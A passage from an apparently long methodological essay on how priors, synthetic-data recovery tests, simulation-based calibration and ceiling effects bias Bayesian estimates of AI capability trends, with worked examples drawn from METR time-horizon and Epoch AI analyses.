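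### How far the posterior moved

Most models have too many parameters for a simple formula for w, so analysts compare each parameter's posterior with its prior. *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions* (2018) defines a measure that *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) calls posterior contraction:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance)/(prior variance)

Contraction is near 1 if the data have removed most of the uncertainty and near 0 if they have removed almost none. In the normal case above, the posterior variance is (1 − w)τ², so contraction equals w.

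A large dataset doesn't guarantee high contraction for every parameter. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow* gives the example of a model of quick decisions in which the estimate of one parameter depends almost entirely on each person's shortest reaction times, so thousands of other responses add little information about it. Similarly, METR has thousands of passes and fails, but the estimated slope of the frontier depends on about a dozen releases.

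Another measure is the overlap between the two distributions, the area that lies under both curves:

overlap = ∫ min(prior density, posterior density)

Identical distributions overlap by 100%. *Population estimates of Bornean orang-utans using Bayesian analysis* treats a parameter as only weakly identified by the data if the overlap is above 35%, a guideline it credits to Gimenez and colleagues. The guideline comes from studies of marked and recaptured animals, where it worked well for parameters that were all probabilities with uniform priors. A growth rate with a normal prior is a different case, so 35% shouldn't be treated as a strict limit.

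The two measures can disagree when applied to the five releases. The last row changes the measured slope to 5 doublings per year, a doubling time of 2.4 months.

| Five releases | Posterior mean | Contraction | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured slope 3 | 2.21 | 38% | 57% |
| Measured slope 3, s² four times as large | 1.89 | 14% | 85% |
| Measured slope 5 | 2.98 | 38% | 16% |

In the last row, the overlap is well below 35%, although the prior still has 62% of the weight, because the measurement was far enough from the prior to move the posterior away from it. The posterior interval runs from 2.21 to 3.75, ending just below the interval from the data alone, which starts at 3.76. Contraction shows nothing unusual, because in this model it doesn't depend on the measured value. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict. An analyst can check for it directly by dividing the gap between the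 measurement and the prior mean by √(τ² + s²), which is 0.81 here. A measured slope of 3 is 1.6 standard deviations from what the prior predicts, so it is compatible with the prior. A slope of 5 is 4.1 standard deviations away, so the analyst should find out what is wrong with the prior or the data before averaging them.

Contraction also depends on how wide the prior was. In the earlier example with two releases three months apart, the standard error was 5.7 doublings a year, so the data gave almost no information about growth. Yet with the prior that failed the predictive check, whose standard deviation was 10, contraction would be 76%, even though the data would have ruled out only growth rates that nobody believed in.

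Both measures can also mislead when the data determine a combination of parameters but not each one separately. In the ten-country example, the results determine only the sum of the trend and the north-south difference, which is 10 points. If the prior standard deviation is 10 points for the trend and 5 for the north-south difference, the trend's variance falls from 100 to 20. That is a contraction of 80%, but swapping the two standard deviations would change the estimated trend from 8 points to 2. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) describes such a parameter as "identified from the prior but not the likelihood". *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) recommends looking beyond summaries of one parameter at a time.

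### Changing the prior to see what happens

A more direct approach is to change the prior and see how much the estimate changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this that takes little computation. The method raises the prior density to a power α, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α and leaves the mean unchanged. The method then does the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer independent observations.

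The method doesn't require fitting the model again. A Bayesian program has usually produced a few thousand draws from the posterior, and each draw θ gets a new weight:

weight = (prior density at θ)^(α − 1)

With α = 2, a draw where the prior density is twice as high counts twice as much. The weighted draws approximate the posterior under the stronger prior. The approximation can fail if a few draws get most of the weight. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore keep α close to 1 and use a version of the method that includes a check for unreliable weights.

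In the five-release example, doubling the prior's exponent lowers the estimate from 2.21 to 2.02 doublings a year, and halving it raises the estimate to 2.43. The estimated doubling time therefore ranges from 4.9 to 5.9 months. Scaling the likelihood instead moves the estimate by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

Kallioinen and colleagues summarise the change as a distance between the old and new posteriors, and suggest 0.05 per doubling of α as the threshold for sensitivity. For a normal posterior, this is roughly a shift of the mean by 0.3 standard deviations or a change in the standard deviation by a factor of 0.3. They diagnose the cause from both results together:

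| Sensitive to the prior | Sensitive to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data carry little information compared with the prior |

The example with five releases and independent errors falls in the second row, because doubling either exponent moves the mean by about half a standard deviation. The earlier check showed that the conflict is mild, but the prior clearly affects the estimate. If s² is four times as large, the example moves to the third row, because strengthening the prior still narrows the posterior substantially while strengthening the likelihood changes little.

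One of their case studies shows why this is worth doing even after a predictive check. They predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which had seemed reasonable in prior predictive checks. But wrist circumference varies much less between people than abdominal circumference, so its coefficient had to be larger. Power-scaling flagged only the wrist coefficient. When they adapted the priors to each measurement's spread, its estimate changed from −1.45 to −1.86. An index of AI ability could have a similar problem if benchmarks with very different spreads of scores all get the same prior.

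Power-scaling has no effect on a flat prior, so it can't test Epoch AI's flat priors for capability and difficulty. It also can't move the centre of a normal prior, which is often the disputed part. In a multilevel model, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, because scaling the intermediate ones too would count the change twice. Scaling the likelihood in such a model acts like adding observations to each group, but not like adding groups. For a trend estimate, it would therefore act like adding attempts by the same AI models, when the analyst needs data from more releases.

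Refitting the model with opposed priors takes more computing time, but it does test the effect of the prior's centre. Suppose a second analyst expects a doubling time of three months, or 4 doublings a year, and is as confident as the first. From the same five releases, the second analyst estimates 3.62 doublings a year, a doubling time of 3.3 months, compared with the first analyst's 5.4. The centres of the priors were 2.29 doublings a year apart and those of the posteriors are 1.41 apart, so 62% of the disagreement remains. This fraction is 1 − w, obtained without a formula, and in more complicated models the same comparison gives a rough idea of how much the prior matters. *Bayesian survival analysis with INLA* (2022) shows that a very different prior leaves the posteriors almost unchanged when the data determine the parameters, and that the posteriors match the chosen prior when the data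 don't.

An analyst can also leave the prior out and compute a profile likelihood, which fixes one parameter at a series of values and finds the best fit the other parameters can achieve at each one. If the curve is nearly flat, those values all fit the data about equally well. *Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease* (2026) uses this check because a Bayesian program will return a posterior even if it comes entirely or mostly from the prior. The study estimates how long cancers stay in each stage, and it counts a cancer type as failing the check if any relevant parameter fails. For the ten countries, a profile likelihood for the trend would be completely flat, because whatever the trend, the north-south difference could account for the rest of the 10 points.

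None of these checks detects a wrong likelihood. If the analyst of the five releases overlooks the correlation and uses s² = 0.4, contraction will be 38% instead of the correct 14%, and the profile likelihood will be too sharply peaked. The model therefore has to include the correlation before any of these checks can measure the prior's influence correctly.

### A singularity date and an axis without scores

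Jonas Moss's reanalysis of METR's results, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives an example of a posterior that matches its prior. Besides the straight and curved trends, Moss fitted a finite-time singularity, in which ability grows without limit as a certain date approaches. The posterior for that date "didn't really move from the prior at all", and Moss concluded that the data were uninformative about it.

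This is because a distant singularity barely bends the part of the curve we can observe. Suppose the time horizon is inversely proportional to some power of the time left until the singularity, and that it grows at 2.57 doublings a year in the middle of a three-year record. If the curves for singularities 10 and 20 years after that midpoint have the same average level and growth during the record, they differ by at most about a tenth of a doubling, or 7%, over those three years. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon is many times larger. A published posterior date with a 95% interval would therefore look like a finding from METR's data, even though it came from Moss's prior.

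Moss did not run a prior sensitivity analysis, explaining that there was a lot of data and the priors probably didn't matter much. This may well be right for the doubling time. But the singularity date is estimated from the same data, and a large dataset does not ensure that the priors matter little for every parameter.

The choice of trend shape can have the same effect without appearing as a parameter. Moss's straight-line fit gives an average arrival date of September 2028 for a one-month horizon, and the quadratic fit gives November 2027. The data hardly favour either shape, so an analyst who reports only one has chosen between those dates by assumption. Contraction and power-scaling within one fit would not reveal this, so the analyst has to compare forecasts from different shapes.

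The four-axis index described earlier has a similar gap. Its Legacy QA axis represents older question-answering tests. Eight benchmarks define this axis most purely, but evaluators last ran them on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 0.9, and no frontier model has a score on any of the eight. Recent models' positions on the axis therefore come from the prior, which links each release to its predecessor and makes improvement more likely. The fitted axis places people ahead of the best AI models, but no one has tested that lead against a current frontier model. The developers acknowledge this and leave the axis out of their forecasts.

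Contraction could give false reassurance here. Suppose an older release's ability has a prior standard deviation of 1, and its scores reduce this to 0.3. The gain from that release to its successor two years later has a prior mean of 2 units and a standard deviation of 0.7. The successor has no scores, but the variance of its ability still falls from 1.49 to 0.58, a contraction of 61%, which comes entirely from the older release's scores. *Practical identifiability in the frame of nonlinear mixed effects models* explains that an unidentified parameter's posterior is sure to match its prior only if the priors are independent and the range allowed for one parameter doesn't depend on the others. Linking releases breaks the first condition, and requiring human experts to be at least as good as generalists breaks both. Refitting with an expected gain of zero would expose the problem, because the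 successor's estimate would fall by the full 2 units.

### METR's penalty on slopes

METR's analysis contained a prior that nobody had chosen as a prior. Its program was supposed to find the horizon and slope that made each AI model's results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it instead maximised

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

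where β is the steepness of the success curve. The subtracted term acts as a normal prior for β centred on zero. A slope of zero would mean that an AI model is as likely to pass a twelve-hour task as a one-minute task, which nobody believes. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow.

The penalty had opposite effects on weak and strong models. When a fitted curve becomes shallower, it still has to match the model's overall pass rate, so it pivots around a point near the middle of the data. Suppose that point is at one hour. A weak model that passes 27% of one-hour tasks (log-odds of −1) has a 50% horizon of 11.3 minutes when β = 0.6. If the penalty lowers β to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length, and the horizon falls to 9.7 minutes. For a strong model that passes 73% of one-hour tasks, the same change raises the horizon from 5.3 hours to 6.2.

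These numbers are only an illustration, but METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on models in between. It also generally lowered 80% horizons for all models. After the correction, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, and earlier models' changed less.

The error also made progress look too fast, because the weak models are mostly old and the strong ones mostly new. The effect on the whole trend was small. If the newest horizon is 25% too high (a later cut of 20% would correct this), the error adds 0.32 doublings. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that would raise the total from 7.5 doublings to 7.8 and shorten the doubling time from 4.7 to 4.5 months. The error would matter more in a comparison of only the last few releases, where 0.32 doublings could be a large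 part of the measured growth.

The analyst could have found the problem without Bayesian software by halving and doubling the penalty, refitting the curves each time, and checking whether the horizons moved. They would have moved most for the newest models, whose horizons lie near the upper end of the task suite, where METR says the fit depends more on modelling assumptions. METR's program still contains the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

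### When relying on the prior is legitimate

An estimate that depends mostly on its prior can still be the best available. If a company has made only two releases, a forecaster who knows how fast the rest of the field is improving should use that knowledge. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) quotes the statistician Dale Poirier's phrase "there is no Bayesian free lunch", meaning that a Bayesian model can produce estimates for unidentified parameters, but we may learn nothing about some of them from the data. The forecaster can use such estimates as long as nobody presents them as findings from the data.

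The prior's width should reflect how far the evidence behind it applies to the case at hand. In the five-release example, the prior was too narrow. Its mean was 1.71 doublings a year and its standard deviation was 0.5, which gave a doubling time under four months a probability of about 0.5%. Yet Kwa and colleagues, the source of the seven-month figure, also reported that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. A standard deviation of 1 would have raised that probability to 10%. The weight on the data would then have been 0.71, the estimate 4.6 months, and the interval would have included the measured slope.

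Pulling estimates towards a well-chosen value can make them more accurate, as Barry found when he moved the AI models' separate slopes towards their average. METR's faulty penalty is mathematically similar, but it pulls slopes towards zero instead of a sensible value such as an average estimated from many AI models.

When a diagnostic flags the prior, the right response depends on how the analyst chose it. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear, because that would be fitting the prior to the data. A warning is a good reason to replace a software default, but an analyst whose prior expressed real knowledge may be right to keep it and report the conflict.

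Publishing the measured slope and its standard error alongside the posterior lets readers apply their own priors. It also prevents double counting. Suppose another forecaster treats the posterior from the five releases (2.21, with a standard deviation of 0.39) as a new measurement and combines it with the same seven-month prior. The result is 2.02, a doubling time of 5.9 months, because the old trend has been counted twice.

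How much prior influence is acceptable also depends on the decision. Suppose an institute will commission harder tasks early if the doubling time is below six months. With independent errors, the analyst who expected seven months gets 5.4 months and the one who expected three gets 3.3, so both would commission the tasks. If correlation makes s² four times as large, they get 6.4 and 3.1 months. The decision then depends on the prior, and the institute needs either a better argument for one of the priors or another year of releases.

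## Testing the method on synthetic data with a known trend

In a recovery test, the analyst chooses a true growth rate, simulates evaluation results from it, and checks whether the method recovers that rate. Repeating the test many times shows whether the method has a directional bias, meaning that it overestimates or underestimates growth on average. The test needs synthetic data because nobody knows the true growth rate of real AI models. Diagnostics such as contraction and power-scaling measure how strongly an estimate depends on its prior, not how far it is from the truth.

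### The steps of a recovery test

Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend a plan that covers the aims, the simulated data, the quantity to estimate, the methods and the measures of performance. For a trend in time horizons, the test could go as follows:

1. Choose a true trend, such as 3 doublings a year.
2. Keep the structure of the real data, including the release dates, companies, task families, task lengths, number of attempts and missing results.
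3. Simulate new results. Each release's ability is the true trend plus a random error, correlated with the error of the company's previous release. Each task's difficulty depends on its length, its family and a random deviation. Ability and difficulty together give the chance of a pass, and a program then draws passes and fails at random.
4. Fit the method exactly as one would to the real data.
5. Record the estimate minus the truth, whether the interval contains the truth, and whether the conclusion has the wrong sign.
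6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times with new random numbers. The average of the recorded errors is the bias, and the share of intervals that contain the truth is the coverage.
7. Change the true trend and start again.

Step 4 includes every filter and rule in the real analysis. If the analyst normally fits the trend only to record-setting AI models, the program has to pick the record-setters by their simulated results. Picking them by their true abilities would use information that no real analyst has, a mistake Morris and colleagues warn against. The analyst should also count the datasets on which the fitting program fails, because these are probably the difficult ones and leaving them out can make the method look better than it is.

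Before running thousands of repetitions, it helps to simulate one very large dataset and look at it. This catches simple mistakes, such as passing a variance to a function that takes a standard deviation.

### Five releases again

In the earlier example, a company made five releases in a year. The measured slope had a standard error of 0.63 doublings a year, and the analyst's prior had a mean of 1.71 and a standard deviation of 0.5. All the distributions are normal, so we can calculate what a simulation would converge to. The prior gets 62% of the weight, so the estimate's bias is 0.62 × (1.71 − true slope).

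| True slope, doublings a year | Average estimate | Bias | Coverage of the 95% interval | Interval entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.36 | 1% | 65% |
| 0 | 1.05 | +1.05 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.75 | 54% | 98% |
| 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.21 | −0.79 | 46% | 100% |

An analyst who ran the test only with a true slope of 1.71 would find no bias and nearly perfect coverage. That result is guaranteed because the prior is centred on 1.71. Even with no releases, the method would return 1.71, and its interval would contain the true slope every time. A recovery test therefore needs true slopes on both sides of the prior's centre, including some that the analyst considers unlikely.

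The results for each true slope should be reported separately. The biases at slopes of 0.5, 1.71 and 3 average to almost zero, although the method is badly wrong at two of those slopes. Morris and colleagues recommend against averaging performance over different true values.

The prior still reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error over a fairly wide range of true slopes, from 0.77 to 2.66 doublings a year, or doubling times from about 16 months down to 4.5. At a true slope of 1.71, for example, the error is 0.24 doublings a year with the prior and 0.63 without it. An analyst who is confident that the true slope is within that range has a good reason to use the prior.

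Low coverage can come from bias or from intervals that are too narrow. To tell these apart, Morris and colleagues suggest also measuring bias-eliminated coverage, which is how often the interval contains the method's own average estimate. For the five releases it is 99.8% at every true slope, so the intervals are wide enough for the random error and the misses come from bias.

More releases reduce this bias. At a true slope of 3, coverage rises from 46% with five quarterly releases to 81% with nine and 90% with thirteen. But when the data themselves are biased, more releases lower coverage. If errors in the human times added 0.3 doublings a year to every measured slope, coverage with a flat prior would fall from 92% with five releases to 47% with thirteen, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value. The analyst should therefore test the method at the size of the real dataset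 and at the size it will probably have in a year or two.

### When the true trend bends

A straight line fitted to evenly spaced releases estimates the average pace of progress over the period, but a forecaster usually wants the current pace. The next table uses the same five releases and prior, and the true pace averages 2 doublings a year in every row.

| True pace, from start to end of the year | Average estimate | Error compared with the pace at the end | Coverage of the pace at the end |
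|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing from 3 to 1 | 1.82 | +0.82 | 41% |
| Steady at 2 | 1.82 | −0.18 | 99% |
| Accelerating from 1 to 3 | 1.82 | −1.18 | 5% |

The method's average estimate is the same in all three simulated scenarios. A flat prior raises coverage for the two bending trends only to 65%. The method estimates the average pace well but the latest pace badly, so the analyst has to decide before the test which of the two is the target.

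A trend with a sudden jump is also useful to simulate. Suppose the company's fourth release gains an extra doubling from a new training method, the fifth keeps that gain, and the underlying pace never changes. The measured slope then rises by 1.2 doublings a year, which looks like a large acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to real capability data, and an analyst could use the same eight as the known trends for generating synthetic data. They include a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Most of the eight can only show steady or accelerating growth (Epoch AI did not allow the quadratic to bend downwards, for example), so the analyst should add some curves that level off.

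### Errors of sign and of magnitude

A sign error means getting the direction of a trend wrong. In the first table, when a company's AI models lose half a doubling a year, the whole 95% interval is above zero in 65% of simulations, so the company would appear to be improving. One company's models can decline, for example because it might replace an expensive model with a cheaper and weaker one, but the record for the whole field can't fall.

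An estimate has a magnitude error when its sign is right but its size is wrong. Reporting only the clear findings often causes this. Suppose an analyst with a flat prior reports that the company's pace differs from the old 1.71 doublings a year only if the 95% interval excludes 1.71. With a standard error of 0.63, the measured difference must be at least 1.24 doublings a year, so any smaller true difference will be exaggerated whenever the analyst reports it.

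| True pace above 1.71 by | Share of simulations with a reported difference | Reports in the wrong direction | Average reported size ÷ true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 19% | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 5% | 3.8 |
| 1.29 | 53% | almost none | 1.4 |

The method's bias is zero when averaged over all simulations. The exaggeration appears only among the results that someone would have published, so a recovery test that recorded only bias would miss it.

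With the informative prior, the analyst makes far fewer claims. When the true pace is 3, the interval excludes 1.71 in 13% of simulations instead of 53%, and in that 13% the reported difference is about 30% too small on average. Whether this is better depends on how harmful a missed acceleration would be compared with a false or exaggerated one.

### How many repetitions are enough

The results of a simulation are themselves estimates. If the true coverage is c, the standard error of the coverage measured in n repetitions is

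√(c(1 − c)/n)

Morris and colleagues calculated that estimating a method's coverage with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 simulation repetitions if the coverage is 95%, and 10,000 in the worst case, when it is 50%. They also reviewed 100 medical statistics articles with simulations and found that 93 didn't mention the standard errors of their simulation estimates. Of the 87 that gave the number of repetitions, only four justified it.

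Detecting a large bias takes far fewer repetitions than detecting a small one. In the five-release example, the estimates at a given true slope have a standard deviation of 0.24, so 100 repetitions give the bias with a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error on the 46% coverage is 5 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish it from 95%. If each Bayesian fit takes an hour, it's better to run 100 repetitions at each of ten true slopes than 1,000 at one. Rare errors need more repetitions, because even if none of 100 simulations gives a slope with the wrong sign, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

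An analyst comparing two methods should fit both to the same simulated datasets. An unusual dataset then affects both methods, so much of the random error cancels out of the comparison.

### Simulation-based calibration

A recovery test at fixed true slopes may reveal an error without showing whether it comes from the prior or from a mistake in the program. Simulation-based calibration is designed to find mistakes in the program. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain that success on a single simulated dataset means little. A correct program can miss the truth by chance, while a faulty one can contain it because its intervals are much too wide. They draw a new truth for every simulation:

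1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from that value.
3. Fit the model and take L draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below the true value. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, the true value and the posterior draws are interchangeable, so every rank from 0 to L is equally likely and the histogram is flat. If the histogram isn't flat, its shape indicates what went wrong.

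| Shape of the histogram | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Hump in the middle | Posteriors are too wide |
| High at both ends | Posteriors are too narrow |
| Sloping up towards high ranks | Estimates are too low |
| Sloping down towards high ranks | Estimates are too high |
| Spikes at the two extreme ranks | Successive posterior draws are correlated |

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so a histogram with 20 bars needs around 400. The procedure also works for measurements at uneven dates, as is usual with AI releases. *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) used it to check two sampling algorithms on astronomical data and found that the two agreed in most cases.

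Talts and colleagues say explicitly that the procedure checks only the computation, so a flat histogram doesn't show that the prior is in the right place. In the five-release example, analysts with priors centred on 1.71 and 4 would both pass, because each would draw the true slopes from their own prior. Averaged over those draws, the 95% interval has exactly 95% coverage. With the first prior, only about 5 of 1,000 true slopes would be above 3, so the poor coverage there would hardly affect the histogram.

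Calibration is also less useful when the prior is implausible. Epoch AI's flat priors for capability and difficulty would fail a predictive check, so calibration with them would test the program mostly on tables that look nothing like real benchmark results.

### Simulating from a different model

If the analyst simulates data from the same model that the method fits, the test only shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true. For example, Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated tables of results with missing entries and compared simple averages with item response theory. In one case, eight cybersecurity products faced different selections of six types of attack, and a weak product faced only easy ones. The ranking by simple averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while item response theory recovered the true ranking perfectly.

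This is good evidence that simple averages can mislead. It is much weaker evidence for item response theory because Kang generated the results with the two-parameter formula that the program then fitted. Kang also simulated 500 trials for each product and attack, whereas METR typically has eight attempts per task. Kang does not claim that real evaluations follow the formula.

Deleting part of a real dataset avoids inventing a model, but there is no known true trend to check the estimates against. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human task times from AI models' results, removed between 10% and 70% of those results at random and refitted. With half of them removed, the new task difficulties had a correlation of 0.97 with the original ones. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and got a median growth rate of 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 from the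 full data. Both results show that the estimates change little when data are removed, but if the full dataset gives a biased answer, the reduced datasets probably will too.

The analyst can test how much an assumption matters by violating it in the simulated data while leaving the method unchanged. Suppose the five releases have correlated errors that make the variance of the estimated slope four times what the method assumes. With a flat prior, the bias is still zero, but coverage falls from 95% to 67%. With the prior centred on 1.71, coverage at a true slope of 1.71 falls only from 99.8% to 89%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards the true value. Testing only at that slope would therefore understate the effect of the correlated errors.

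Calibration histograms can reveal the same kind of mismatch. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) notes that the ranks should not be uniform when the simulated data and the fitted model differ, and uses the size of the departure from uniformity to compare how robust models are to the mismatch. For the five releases with correlated errors, the histogram would be high at both ends, and the 95% interval would contain 82% of the true values drawn from the prior.

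An analyst could run a realistic test of this kind on METR's method by simulating data from Nguyen and Fithian's item response model, which specifies every step from a task's length to a pass or fail. The analyst would set the AI models' abilities to follow a known trend, then draw task difficulties and attempt results at random from the item response model. The analyst would then fit METR's separate logistic curves and straight line to the simulated data and check whether they recover the trend, even though the data violate several of their assumptions.

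A test on synthetic data needs a careful definition of the true trend. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a steady rise in ability makes the true horizon rise sharply between those lengths. The analyst has to choose whether the true trend is the growth in ability or in horizon. The true horizon is the task length at which the average success rate over all possible tasks is 50%. The analyst has to calculate that average because the horizon isn't a parameter of the simulation. If there is no convenient formula, Morris and colleagues recommend estimating the true value from a simulated dataset so large that its random error is negligible.

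The success curves in Barry's March 2026 comparison for METR would make good alternatives. One combines the 99.5% ceiling on success with correlated attempts. If METR's method recovers the trend from data generated with several of these curves, its result is unlikely to depend on the logistic shape. Barry wrote that he hoped to use simulations to study errors in the task lengths as well, for which SIMEX had given a wide range of possible corrections.

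### Testing a prior that expects improvement

The prior in the four-axis index described earlier assumes that a new release is probably better than its predecessor. A fair test of this prior must include simulated AI model families that get worse. Suppose each release is 0.5 units less able than the one from a year earlier, while the prior for the yearly gain has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If we know the earlier release's ability exactly, the estimated change depends on how precisely the new release's scores measure its ability.

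| Standard error from the new release's scores | Average estimated change (truth: −0.5) | Wrongly estimated as better | Coverage of the 95% interval | Wrongly estimated as better if the prior mean is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.20 | 16% | 76% | 2% |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | 84% | 41% | 16% |
| 1 | +0.70 | almost 100% | 5% | 31% |

The last column uses a prior that still links the two releases but is centered on no change. This prior also produces errors, but they come from noisy scores and always occur less than half the time. With the improvement prior, the average estimate shows a gain despite a true decline once the standard error exceeds about 0.35.

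A full test would simulate the whole index with the real pattern of missing scores. Some simulated families should improve, some stay level and some decline, and the program should not be given these labels. The program would then fit each dataset twice, once with the improvement prior and once with a prior that expects no change. Comparing the two fits would separate the benefit of linking related releases from the effect of assuming progress.

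The test should also include the forecast, because the index forecasts by extending the highest ability reached so far. In a synthetic family whose ability only declines, that record stays at the level of the first release. If the method reports a rising record for such a family, the rise comes from the prior and random overestimates. The analyst can measure this false growth in units per year and compare it with the growth reported for real AI models.

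Simulating a decline in every family is useful even though such a decline is unlikely. If a method can't detect a decline when there is one, finding an improvement with it is little evidence of progress.

### Detecting a sudden doubling in speed

Ho and colleagues used synthetic data to ask how soon their benchmark method would detect a sudden acceleration. In their main example, capability rises at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards, while new benchmarks continue to get harder at the old rate. The example settings in their appendix are:

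- 600 AI models, released at random dates over ten years
- 30 benchmarks, of which each AI model takes a random quarter
- only scores between 5% and 95%
- normally distributed noise in capability, with a standard deviation of 0.05 units

Sixty releases a year is close to the rate in the real data, which cover 179 AI models from 2023 to late 2025. The simulated table is somewhat fuller than the real one, which has scores in 19% of its cells.

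The method first estimates every AI model's capability from the simulated scores. It then fits two joined straight lines to the frontier models, choosing the date of the bend as well as the slopes. If the second slope divided by the first exceeds a threshold, the method reports an acceleration.

With the baseline amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when progress sped up across all AI models. This is plausible given the assumptions. If growth doubles from its real rate of 0.55 units a year, a model released three months later is 0.14 units above the old trend line, nearly three times the standard deviation of the noise.

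Noise affected detection time the most. Increasing it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all AI models accelerated than when a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold one.

Ho and colleagues also simulated data with no acceleration. The method falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. With so many false alarms, a detection is only weak evidence of acceleration. If there is a 10% chance that progress has really doubled in speed, and the method detects 90% of real doublings, then only about one alarm in five would be real at a 38% false-alarm rate, compared with two in three at a 5% rate.

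Epoch AI's public summary describes the detection of a doubling within two to three months as reliable but doesn't give the false-alarm rate. In the paper, Ho and colleagues are more cautious, calling their detector "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommending it only for flagging possible accelerations for people to investigate. Raising the threshold would lower the false-alarm rate but delay detection, so the two-to-three-month figure means little without the 38% false-alarm rate.

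The simulated data also make detection easier than it would be in practice. They come from the same S-shaped formula that the method fits, with one capability value per AI model. The noise is independent from one release to the next, whereas real releases from the same company have correlated noise. The simulated acceleration is abrupt, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a real one might be more gradual. Adding a one-off jump to the simulations would be particularly important, because a jump can produce a false alarm even when the pace of progress is the same before and after it.

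Some details of the simulation are unclear. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times that affect either 25% or 100% of AI models, while the appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and a narrow scenario that affects 10% of models. The published formula also includes noise only before the acceleration. This may be a misprint, but if the code also left out the later noise, releases after the change would lie exactly on the new line and the acceleration would be too easy to detect. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so others can check this and rerun the test with correlated noise.

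### METR's test with altered results

When the true trend is unknown, an analyst can still test a method by altering real data in a way that should move the estimate in a known direction. Barry's altered results for Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, are an example. Better results shouldn't lower a horizon, but changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

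The original horizons imply a fitted curve with a slope of about 0.6, and the altered ones imply a slope of about 0.9. The curves cross at a task length of roughly five hours. The altered curve predicts more successes below that length, as it should, but fewer above it. For a 20-hour task, the predicted success rate falls from about 42% to 33%, although Barry hadn't changed any result on a long task. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the long end of the curve.

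The lower figure is probably better, because it is close to the 8 hours 20 minutes that Barry got when all AI models shared one slope. So the test exposed an error in the original 12-hour figure rather than a problem with the altered data.

This test covers one AI model's horizon and doesn't measure the bias of the trend. The fall from 12 hours to 9 is 0.4 doublings, which would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 only from 4.7 to 4.9 months. As with METR's penalty on slopes, the error matters more when comparing the last few releases, where 0.4 doublings is about two months of progress.

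## Handling ceilings, missing results and selective reporting

Real results often have gaps that depend on the scores, whereas simulated results are complete unless the analyst deletes some. The best models pass nearly everything in a test suite, developers publish some scores and withhold others, and evaluators stop running old benchmarks. All of these can bias a trend, and collecting more results in the same way doesn't remove the bias.

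### A model that passes every task

Suppose the hardest five tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours, and a model passes all five. If the success curve has a slope of 1, a model with a horizon of h hours passes a 16-hour task with probability h/(h + 16). The likelihood of five passes is then

(h/(h + 16))^5

The probability of passing all five is 0.03 at a horizon of 16 hours, 0.33 at 64 hours, 0.62 at 160 and 0.95 at 1,600. It keeps rising towards 1, so no horizon fits best, and above a few thousand hours the curve is practically flat. A model with a horizon below 19.5 hours would have less than a 5% chance of passing all five, so 19.5 hours is a lower bound with 95% confidence, but the results give no upper bound.

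A Bayesian program will still report one. The table shows its output for the same five passes if the prior is flat in the logarithm of the horizon up to some limit.

| Longest horizon the prior allows | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 86 hours | 19 to 156 hours |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 430 hours | 34 to 1,860 hours |
| 80,000 hours (a working lifetime) | 3,100 hours | 53 to 68,000 hours |

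Even the lower end of the interval moves with the prior, so the bound of 19.5 hours is the safer figure to publish. If the model fails one of the five tasks, the likelihood peaks at 64 hours and then falls towards zero. An unbounded flat prior then gives an interval from 11 to 2,500 hours. This interval is still very wide, but its upper end now comes from the failure and the assumed slope.

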